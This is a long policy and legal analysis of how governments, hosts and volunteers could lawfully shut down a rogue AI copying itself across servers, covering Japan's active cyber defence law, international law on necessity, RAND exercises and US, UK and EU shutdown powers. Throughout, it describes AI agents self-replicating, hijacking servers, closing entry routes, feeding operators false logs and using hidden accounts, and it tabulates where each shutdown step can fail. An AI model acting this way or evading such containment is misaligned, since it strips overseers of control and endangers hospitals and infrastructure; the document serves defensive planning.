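Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (2025), in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について*, sets out the procedure:

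1. If there is no good reason to think the server is in Japan, only officers of the national agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister, who checks that the operation is within international law.
2. The oversight commission approves the operation. It has a chair and four other members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of the Diet.
3. Officers log in remotely, often through a weakness in the server, and look for the attacker's programs.
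4. They stop or delete those programs, or change the settings to keep the attacker out.

If there is no time to get the commission's approval, officers can act first and notify it promptly afterwards. The commission can then make recommendations, but it cannot undo a deletion. The office's explanation mentions no exception for consulting the foreign minister, so an urgent operation abroad still seems to require it.

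An AI breaking into hospitals would probably meet the threshold of danger. A copy running quietly on a rented server is a harder case. The government told the Diet that malware that had not yet done anything could require urgent action if it was in regular contact with a command server and the attacker could use it at any moment. A rogue AI might not need a command, but officers would still need some evidence that it was likely to cause serious harm.

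Getting into the server could also be difficult. The National Cybersecurity Office assumes that a hijacked server can normally be entered the same way the attacker got in, unless the attacker has since closed that route, which a capable AI might well do.

The Self-Defense Forces have a narrower role. The prime minister can deploy them only if someone outside Japan has carried out a highly organised and planned attack on important computers, such as those of the government, infrastructure operators or certain defence companies. The attack must threaten serious harm to the nation, the military's special skills or information must be indispensable, and the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, must agree. The military then works jointly with the police. Under separate provisions, it can also protect its own computers and those of American forces in Japan.

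In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Yamaguchi (2025) interprets the main military power as aimed at foreign governments and hackers they support. The police would therefore normally deal with a rogue AI that no state was using.

### What companies must do

The new duties apply mainly to designated infrastructure operators. In July 2025 there were 257, in 15 sectors including electricity, water, railways and finance. These operators must tell the government which products they use in certain important computers and report security incidents that affect those computers. An operator that fails to report and then ignores an order to do so faces a fine of up to ¥2 million.

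However, any server's administrator might receive a police order. The National Police Agency's *規制の事前評価書（簡素化 C）* (2025), an assessment of the new power, did not estimate the burden on businesses because the people involved and the steps required would vary so much between attacks. For a rogue AI on a Japanese cloud, such an order could be the most useful part of the law, because the company could switch off the rented machine without the police having to find a way into it.

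The law gives companies no power to enter anyone else's server. Jxck points out that Japan's ban on unauthorised access is unchanged, and that victims have no procedure for requesting a neutralisation. Victims can report the crime, but the police decide how to respond.

### The GMO attack and use so far

GMO Internet Group, a Japanese company, tested that last point within a month. In October 2026 hackers broke into its service that rents servers to people who run automated currency-trading software. The attack may have affected up to 26,739 servers (Stan, 2026, *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*). Customers reported trades they had not made, and the hackers demanded money and threatened to misuse accounts at more than 70 brokers.

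GMO refused to pay. On 24 October it asked the government to trace, block and neutralise the hackers' infrastructure, which it said would be the first use of the new powers. GMO is not a designated infrastructure operator, but the police power does not require it to be one.

Four days later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* that the government wanted to disable the computers behind the recent attacks. The same day, GMO confirmed that a website displaying a customer's personal details had gone offline. Jiji Press' *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026) reports that GMO had been working with other companies on the problem, but does not identify who took the site down. The takedown could have been an ordinary removal by a hosting company.

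The communications ministry also asked telecoms companies to block a website it linked to the attack. Blocking is usually gentler than breaking into a server. But according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Seeks Website Block after GMO Cyberattack* (2026), it could infringe the secrecy of communications that Japan's constitution guarantees, because it involves tracking where all users go online.

No confirmed use of the neutralisation power was public by early December. The police may still have used it, because Jxck expects them not to announce individual operations. The commission must report to the Diet how many operations it was asked to approve, how many it approved and how many it heard about only afterwards. Those figures should eventually show whether the police use the urgency exception routinely.

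### Whether deleting software abroad breaches sovereignty

Most of Japan's operations are likely to involve other countries. The police traced 99.4% of the attack-related traffic they observed in 2024 to foreign internet addresses, although many of those addresses probably belonged to hijacked machines controlled from elsewhere.

An officer in Tokyo who deletes a program from a server in São Paulo is exercising Japanese state power in Brazil. States generally accept that one country's police may not operate in another without its consent, because each state is sovereign over its own territory. They disagree about how this rule applies when police act remotely.

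| Position | Who holds it | Deleting one AI copy from a foreign server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereignty is a principle, but not a separate rule that a cyber operation can break | United Kingdom | Lawful unless it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention |
| A cyber operation breaches sovereignty only if its effects are more than negligible | Germany, Canada | Probably lawful if the server otherwise keeps working |
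| Unauthorised access to a system in another state can itself be a breach | African Union, China | Probably a breach |

The British attorney general set out the first of these positions in a 2018 speech. Yamaguchi describes the other two and places Japan among the states that look at effects. Canada has disabled attackers' servers abroad since 2019 to stop them stealing data from its government's networks, according to the National Cybersecurity Office.

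Japan's government told the Diet that its operations would be the minimum necessary and should not greatly affect a server's normal functions. That is plausible for a hijacked university server, where the AI is an intruder. It is less plausible for a private cluster whose owner bought it to run the AI, because deleting the AI would remove the cluster's main function. Keeping to the minimum is also harder on shared servers. Yamaguchi mentions that when US Cyber Command hacked Islamic State's online accounts, it had to show that it would affect only the group's data, because civilians' data was on the same servers.

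A government can't safely choose whichever view of sovereignty suits it. If the AI has copied itself to a server in China, the Chinese government will judge the operation by its own view. The state that deletes the AI therefore needs either consent or a legal justification for what would otherwise be a breach.

### When the other state has done something wrong

One possible justification is a countermeasure. This is an act that would normally break international law, but that a state may take to make another state that has wronged it comply with its obligations. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand that the other state stop, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

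A rogue AI is a difficult case because the state where it runs may have done nothing wrong. If Brazilian officials neither released the AI nor know where it is, Brazil has not attacked anyone. Yamaguchi similarly says that attacks by criminal gangs and political hackers do not count as a state's violation of sovereignty unless that state supports them.

Brazil might still be at fault if it knew about the copy and did nothing. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers often call this a duty of due diligence. Some governments believe it applies to cyber attacks, but others doubt that it is binding in such cases.

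The duty also requires only reasonable efforts. A state would probably meet it by ordering its cloud companies to remove the AI, even if they missed some copies. Sending the government a server's exact address and a clear account of the danger would at least establish that it knew. If it then refused to act, a countermeasure would be easier to justify.

*Corfu Channel* also limits what an injured state may do in another state's territory. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, and the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning. But the court also ruled that the Royal Navy violated Albanian sovereignty when it later swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. Albania's failure to clear the mines did not by itself make the sweep lawful.

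### Necessity, condition by condition

The plea of necessity excuses a state that breaks an obligation to another state in order to prevent a disaster, even if the other state is not at fault. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for the plea in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of customary law.

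A standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to salvage the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The oil threatened the British coast whether or not Liberia was at fault.

In November 2024 a Japanese government expert panel concluded that necessity would be easier to use in practice than countermeasures, because it does not require proof of an earlier wrong. Germany has said that necessity may allow a state to respond actively to a cyber attack when the conditions for countermeasures or self-defence are not met.

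Suppose a copy of a rogue AI on a hijacked university server in Brazil is breaking into the control systems of Japanese electricity companies, and Japan wants to delete the copy. Article 25 would require the following.

Japan must be protecting an **essential interest**, such as its people's lives or the basic functions of the state. Protecting the electricity supply would almost certainly qualify, but recovering a developer's stolen model probably would not by itself.

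The peril must be grave and imminent. The Netherlands has said that a total loss of internet access or a severe shock to the financial markets might qualify, but mere inconvenience would not. Germany and the Czech Republic would include the failure of critical infrastructure. The harm doesn't have to have started, but Japan needs more than a suspicion. Yamaguchi cites research arguing that a state could not hack back over malware found in an infrastructure system if it didn't know what would trigger the malware or what damage it might do. Japan would have a much stronger case against an AI that was already changing settings at a power station than against one that had only copied itself.

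The plea would fail if Japan had another effective way to protect the electricity supply, even a slower or more expensive one. For example, the companies might be able to block the AI's traffic, or the university might be able to unplug the server in time. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because most hosts would cooperate if someone reached them. Other copies of the AI are a further difficulty, because if 100 servers could continue the attack, deleting the copy on one of them might not protect anything.

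**The action must not seriously harm the other country's essential interests**, or those of the international community as a whole. For example, Japan may not disable Brazil's power supply to save its own. Deleting one program from a university server should be acceptable, unless the server also controls something like a hospital's equipment.

Some treaties exclude the plea of necessity, and the plea cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. Japan's operations are meant to stay well below what would count as a use of force.

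A state cannot rely on necessity if it substantially helped to cause the emergency. Yamaguchi warns that a government could lose this defence if the attack exploited a well-known flaw that the government should have fixed. If an American model escaped from its developer, Japan might meet this condition more easily than the United States. The developer's mistakes would not automatically count as the American government's, but Brazil could argue that weak American regulation had contributed to the escape.

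### Objections to relying on necessity

The state that wants to act is also the first to judge whether it may, so a government that exaggerated the danger could use necessity to justify breaking into almost any foreign server. Yamaguchi recommends drawing up response plans before an attack, with less intrusive measures to try first, so that the government can later show why deletion was the only effective option. Such plans would also reduce the risk that critics judge the decision by facts nobody had at the time.

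International courts have treated the plea of necessity strictly. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, Hungary argued that environmental dangers excused its withdrawal from a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice accepted that necessity was part of customary law but rejected Hungary's argument. It found that the dangers were not sufficiently established or imminent, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that Hungary had helped to create the situation.

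The court said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. A government might use this argument to justify acting against an AI that was spreading but had not yet attacked anything. But it would need unusually strong evidence, because people may disagree about what such an AI would do next.

Necessity is also a poor basis for a permanent programme. It excuses exceptional acts, so a government that relied on it every week would find it harder to argue that each case was exceptional. Secrecy makes that argument harder still. Yamaguchi wants Japan to publish its reasons and legal assessment after operations against foreign states, which would help persuade other governments, but Japan may prefer not to reveal what its police can do.

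Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, Article 27 of the same articles leaves open whether the acting state must pay for the damage, so Japan might have to compensate the Brazilian university for lost research data. The plea also does not give the officer who deleted the AI a defence in a Brazilian criminal court, where any immunity would be a separate question.

For a rogue AI, I think necessity is still a better justification than countermeasures, as long as governments treat it as a last resort. Countermeasures are justified only if another state is at fault, which may not be the case. The conditions for necessity depend mainly on the danger and the alternatives, which should decide the matter.

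### When a private hacker's act counts as the state's

Only states can plead necessity or take countermeasures under these rules. A private person's hacking therefore raises a prior question of attribution, which in this context means treating that person's act as a state's. Three of the International Law Commission's articles are especially relevant:

- Article 5 covers people or organisations that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are acting in that capacity.
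- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

General encouragement does not satisfy Article 8. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that American funding, training and arms for the Contra rebels did not make their abuses American acts. That would have required the United States to have effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The usual example for Article 11 is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Iran became responsible for the militants' occupation once its leaders approved it and decided to continue it.

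| Who deletes the AI from a foreign server | Does it count as the state's act? |
| --- | --- |
| A contractor following government orders | Yes, under Article 8, and perhaps Article 5 if a law gives it public powers |
| An Estonian league volunteer on an official call-out | Probably, under Article 5 |
| The same volunteer acting alone from home | No |
| An uninvited volunteer | No, unless a government adopts the act under Article 11 |

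The American programme requires written direction for its contractors, which makes attribution fairly clear. If a contractor attacked a server outside its orders, the government could argue that the company acted on its own. That argument is weaker for a league volunteer on a call-out, because under Article 7 a state remains responsible when people exercising its authority exceed their instructions.

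If a contractor's operation is attributed to the state, the state must answer for it but can also plead necessity. An uninvited volunteer who deletes a copy in Brazil has probably not violated Brazilian sovereignty, because the duty to respect sovereignty is owed between states. But the volunteer cannot use the state's plea of necessity and can still be prosecuted in Brazil and at home.

The deletion might become an act of the state if a minister announced afterwards that the government accepted the operation as its own. Thanking the volunteer would not normally be enough, because approval alone is not adoption. A government could also be accused of breaching its own duty of due diligence if it knew volunteers were planning attacks from its territory and let them continue.

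### Asking for consent instead

A state can avoid most of these arguments by getting the other state's consent. Brazilian police could contact the university, or authorise Japan to carry out the deletion. The university's permission would help under computer-crime law, but the university cannot waive Brazil's sovereignty.

The Budapest Convention contains one exception to the need for government permission. Article 32 lets police in one member state view publicly available data stored in another, and access private data there if someone with lawful authority to disclose it voluntarily agrees. Japan and Brazil are both members, so a Japanese officer could examine the university's logs under this rule if the university consented.

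Article 32 covers access to data, not deletion. It is also less useful for rented cloud capacity because, according to guidance from the committee of the convention's member states, a service provider probably cannot validly consent to disclosing its users' data.

For anything else, the normal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to gather evidence or take other legal steps. The same committee found in 2014 that replies typically took six to 24 months. That delay may be acceptable in a fraud trial, but it is too long for stopping an AI that spreads as fast as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

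Faster channels exist. Each member of the Budapest Convention has a contact point, available at all hours, that can arrange for data to be preserved quickly. This protects evidence but does not stop the AI. A second protocol to the convention, which opened for signature in 2022, provides for emergency requests between states that have joined it, mainly to obtain information. An emergency means a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, so an AI that was only copying itself might not qualify.

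An informal call from one police force to another may therefore be the quickest official step. The receiving force can warn the host, or use emergency powers if its own law provides suitable ones. This depends on the two forces trusting each other.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could extend formal cooperation to countries outside the Budapest system. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. More than 70 states have signed, including China and Russia, which have not joined the Budapest Convention. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and ratification often takes years, so a government that faced a rogue AI soon probably could not rely on it. The treaty also would not authorise a remote deletion, because Article 5 protects state sovereignty and gives no member the right to exercise official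 powers in another's territory.

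## Government exercises and plans for a rogue AI on the internet

A call from one police force to another helps only if both know what they want done. In 2025 the research institute RAND had American officials and analysts rehearse a rogue AI emergency. Every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but none was sure how.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

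The scenario came in two parts:

- A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
- A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

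About 50 people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied from one official among 12 players in the third run to 11 officials and no analysts in the fourth.

The players first wanted to know who had carried out the attack and whether more were coming. They also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but did not know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off. Lacking a better list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.

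Their priorities for the future were a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, tougher infrastructure with backups, and a response plan written before a crisis. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. Officials would therefore need the owners' cooperation even with full legal power to act.

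Two of the groups discussed what the public should do, and both were divided. Some players thought the danger might justify a kind of civil defence, with civilians destroying machines that could pose a risk. Others called this vigilantism and warned that it could wreck systems needed to end the crisis. The groups agreed only that the government would need clear public messages. A volunteer hoping for official guidance in the first days might therefore get none, or get contradictory messages.

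### Why attribution shaped the foreign response

The players' foreign policy depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks.

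The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close technical help, so a wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible could have ruled out the right response a week later. Players in all four runs suggested investing in faster attribution and said a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure better and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

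These exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The scenario set the AI's capabilities in advance, and no player had to carry out a shutdown. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects more broadly to similar exercises that AI companies have reportedly been running, arguing that cyber policy has followed the same script for 30 years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and the scenario itself becomes evidence of the threat. That is a good reason not to treat the Robot Insurgency as a forecast, but the finding that the players lacked a plan does not depend on how likely the scenario is.

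### Gaps in detection, escalation and containment

In RAND's July 2025 study of loss-of-control incidents, Somani and colleagues found similar gaps at the earlier stage of detection. They report that governments and developers have no common framework for deciding which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Open models are even harder to monitor, because people can run and modify them where nobody is watching.

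The study recommends that governments agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, track computing resources, and consider making incident reports mandatory. Developers would write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Government AI security institutes would help with coordination and safety research. The recommendations divide the work sensibly, but they do not put one body in charge of an incident that crosses several companies and countries, so players managing one would still have had to decide during the crisis who was in charge.

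For containment, Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the US government's survival or human welfare on a vast scale. Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the exercise, examines three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice, and is skeptical of all of them.

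A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. The strongest effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centres might be especially well shielded. People would lose the power and communications they needed to fight the AI, and the AI might recover from backups. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states.

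**Shutting down the internet** could stop copies of a rogue AI from spreading or working together, but the internet has few central points of failure. Disrupting the routes between networks would require control of most of the large backbone companies, many of them abroad. Disabling the domain-name system looks easier, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would not delete any copies, and responders would have to do that without the internet.

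Defenders could send other AI programs after a rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. To beat a capable opponent, such a program might need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it too. Its makers could give it an advantage by running it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find.

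Vermeer thinks these AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but still considers them highly speculative. Like the Welchia worm, they would have to break into other people's machines. Japan's police could not plausibly get approval for each server fast enough to keep up with them, and no American warrant covers machines worldwide.

The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, but Vermeer expects them to be better than global ones wherever responders can identify the target. Its main practical conclusion is that governments should plan with companies and other countries so that they can act locally and together instead of resorting to desperate global measures.

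### What the 2026 American measures allow

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This arrangement cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models. Nothing in the order lets an official tell a hosting company to disconnect an AI.

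Two of its provisions are still relevant here. The first requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry that "coordinates and deconflicts" scanning for software flaws, so that defenders do not duplicate or disrupt one another's searches. The second requires the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, which would include a volunteer who sent an AI agent to hunt for a rogue AI on strangers' servers.

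The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is weaker still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check it, an outside auditor and a board committee. They also agreed that companies should ensure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds might well host a copy of a rogue AI, did not sign.

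A bill in Congress would go further by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after consulting commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*), which would help investigators.

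The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer AI systems to others, if those systems cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. It would not apply to a university whose server was hijacked. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which may explain the gap. The bill was still in committee in late November.

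### Why pulling the plug could take too long

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut an AI's electricity. They placed a power cut at the end of a series of steps, each of which could fail.

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
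| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the building's computers | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
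| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the AI has moved abroad |

Colgan and colleagues give the example of an agent that a medium-sized company has adapted from a licensed model and runs in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds its own operator false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. If the companies involved will not act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. Ordering a utility to cut the power might achieve little, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection.

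The paper limits its argument to an AI that cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. It also points out that running a model takes much less computing than training it, so a copy could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

The federal government has firmer powers over its own computers. In December 2020, for example, its cybersecurity agency ordered civilian departments to disconnect SolarWinds software that hackers had compromised. The president can also close communications facilities under the Communications Act of 1934, but for wired networks this requires a state or threat of war. A rogue AI that no country directed would not easily meet that condition.

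### British and European emergency powers

British ministers have a broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of communications. The regulations can allow property to be requisitioned or destroyed, so they could probably require a data centre to switch off a server. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a few AI copies on rented servers would be unlikely to meet its conditions.

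A narrower power in the Communications Act 2003 lets the government have a network or communications service suspended to protect public safety or national security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let the government direct regulated organisations to take specific steps against a national security threat, such as isolating a high-risk system.

The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires member states to let their regulators give binding instructions to essential companies, including large cloud and data-centre providers, to prevent or remedy an incident. This power is closer to a disconnection order than the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market, because it applies to the hosting company. Regulators could not use it against a private cluster outside the directive's scope, and they would have to know which company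 to instruct.

### How much removal is enough

Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI are running, and each makes one more copy every day. Responders then remove a fraction *f* of the total. The number of copies is multiplied each day by

2 × (1 − *f*)

Responders must therefore remove more than half of the copies each day to reduce their number. If they remove 40% a day, the number is multiplied by 1.2 each day and reaches about 6,200 after ten days. If they remove 60%, it is multiplied by 0.8 each day and falls to about 107 in the same time.

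Coordination can decide which side of that line responders are on. Suppose two teams each find 40% of the copies every day.

| How the teams' lists overlap | Share removed each day | Copies after ten days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both find the same copies | 40% | About 6,200 |
| They overlap by chance | 64% | About 37 |
| They divide up the search and never overlap | 80% | None |

The teams do the same amount of searching in each case.

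The example assumes that copies all reproduce at the same rate, never run out of suitable hosts and do not react to removals. It also assumes that responders can keep removing a constant percentage, which gets harder as the numbers grow. A team that could remove only 800 copies a day, or 40% of the first day's total, would face more than 205,000 after ten days, while a team that could remove 1,200 a day would finish on the third day. The same capacity therefore helps far more early than late, which is the strongest argument for letting more people help and also a reason to give them separate lists.

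### What evaluations say about self-replication

The rate of one copy a day is illustrative rather than measured. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (April 2025) tested five leading models on tasks a self-replicating AI would need to perform, such as obtaining computing power and keeping itself running. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only nine groups. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the success rate on such tests at around 60%, up from about 5% in 2023.

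Those models are now old. Colgan and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They also reported that agents had obtained and used accounts that their operators did not know about.

However, moving an agent is easier than moving the model behind it. The July agents still depended on OpenAI's servers. A self-sufficient copy would have to take the model's weights with it and find suitable hardware. That should slow its spread, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how fast such copies would multiply in real conditions.

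### Trickbot and the cost of working separately

A second operation can damage the first as well as duplicate its work, but the arithmetic includes only the wasted effort. Two American campaigns against the Trickbot botnet overlapped in autumn 2020, when officials feared that criminals would use the botnet to spread ransomware before the presidential election.

On 22 September someone sent infected computers a false update directing them to take instructions from themselves instead of from Trickbot's servers. It happened again on 1 October, and Krebs on Security reported both incidents the next day. The Washington Post then identified US Cyber Command as the source. On 12 October Microsoft announced that it and several partners had obtained a court order to disable Trickbot's servers. Press accounts described Microsoft's effort as separate from Cyber Command's.

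So Trickbot's operators had almost three weeks' warning that someone was attacking their network. They replaced servers as Microsoft took them down, and Microsoft went after the replacements. By 18 October, Microsoft had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified. There is no public evidence that the military operation damaged Microsoft's case, and the combined pressure may have helped. But the military and Microsoft were fortunate that Trickbot's operators responded only at human speed.

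A rogue AI might need only minutes to learn from a clumsy first attempt to shut it down. If a volunteer deleted one copy, the others could detect that it had stopped responding and move before the police reached them. The deletion could also destroy logs that showed where those copies were. Even a false update like the one used against Trickbot makes copies harder to find, because anyone watching a known server can no longer see a computer that has stopped contacting it.

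A volunteer might also attack a machine that investigators were using. If the police had left one copy of the AI running to trace the others, its activity would look to an outsider exactly like that of an undiscovered copy.

Deconfliction needs a shared record of who is acting against which server, and when. The clearinghouse in the June executive order could be a starting point, but its job is to coordinate scans for software flaws, not takedowns. The record would have to be closed to the public for the same reason that the IT Army's open target lists would fail against an AI. It might also need a separate communications system, because a rogue AI might have compromised the ordinary ones, as players in one of RAND's exercises pointed out.

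### Sabotage as deterrence, and as a pretext

Some strategists want governments to be ready to attack AI systems well before one escapes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead, or pushed ahead so recklessly that it might lose control, its rivals could disrupt the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and move to physical attacks on data centres if those failed.

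The argument is that each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage a project that went too far. This works only if rivals can see how far a project has got and agree on what counts as too far. Nuclear powers can watch for missile launches, but a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside. A state that feared it was about to fall behind might therefore strike too early. Sabotage would also be less useful once an AI had spread, because there would be no single project left to disable.

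The proposal makes a false alarm more dangerous. A government that wanted to damage a rival's data centre could claim that a rogue AI was running there. The rival could disprove this only by letting outsiders inspect its most valuable machines, which it would probably refuse to do. The strict conditions for pleading necessity offer some protection, but a state would usually not have to show that it had met them until after the attack.

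Conversely, a state that had attacked another could falsely blame an AI that had escaped its control. RAND's players would then have been deciding whether to mobilise against that state or ask it for help. Independent investigators whom both sides trusted, or the back channel that the players wanted, could make either lie harder to sustain.

Volunteers would add to the confusion. If American volunteers disabled a cluster in China because they believed it was running a rogue AI, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States on one of their data centres. Under a policy of mutual sabotage, the first move of a government operation would look the same. The volunteers' act would probably not be legally attributable to the United States, but Chinese officials might have to decide how to respond before anyone could establish that.

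## Who could lawfully act against each kind of server

A cluster in a rival state is probably the hardest place to stop a rogue AI, but copies could be running in easier places at the same time. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American developer, takes the model's weights with it and is soon running on four hosts:

- the developer's own servers in Oregon;
- cloud capacity in Frankfurt, which the AI has rented from a German company under an invented name;
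- a server at a state university in Ohio, which the AI has hijacked;
- a private cluster in a state hostile to the United States, whose owner knows what is running on it and wants to keep it.

Nobody is directing the AI. Its copies are breaking into the network of a hospital company in Pennsylvania.

The table compares what six actors could do to each kind of server. The contractor has joined the programme under the August 2026 memorandum, and the official volunteer belongs to the Ohio Cyber Reserve. "No" means entering or disrupting the server would be a crime. Anyone may report any of the servers to its operator.

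| Who acts | Developer's servers, Oregon | Rented cloud, Frankfurt | Hijacked server, Ohio | Willing owner's cluster, hostile state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting provider | Yes: the developer is the host | Yes: its contract with the customer | Yes: the university is responsible for the machine | The owner could, but refuses |
| Developer | Yes: its own machines | Only through the cloud company or a court; entry breaks German law | Only if the university agrees; otherwise the CFAA | No: CFAA and local law |
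| Company under attack | No: CFAA | No: CFAA. **Unsettled:** whether German necessity law would justify it | Only if the university agrees; otherwise the CFAA | No: CFAA and local law |
| Vetted contractor | Only if the developer hires it | **Unsettled:** the memorandum requires a foreign group; German law still applies | Yes, if the university hires it. **Unsettled:** helping the FBI under a warrant | **Unsettled:** the owner may not be a "foreign group"; local law still applies |
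| Official volunteer | Probably not: outside the unit's task | No: CFAA and German law | Yes: the governor's order and the university's consent | No: CFAA and local law |
| Uninvited volunteer | No: CFAA | No: CFAA and German law. **Unsettled:** necessity | No: CFAA. **Unsettled:** necessity | No: CFAA and local law |

In Oregon, Frankfurt and Ohio, the people responsible for the machines would probably want to remove the AI and need no new law to do so. But they may not know it is there, so the other five actors can help most with the Frankfurt server by sending the cloud company convincing evidence.

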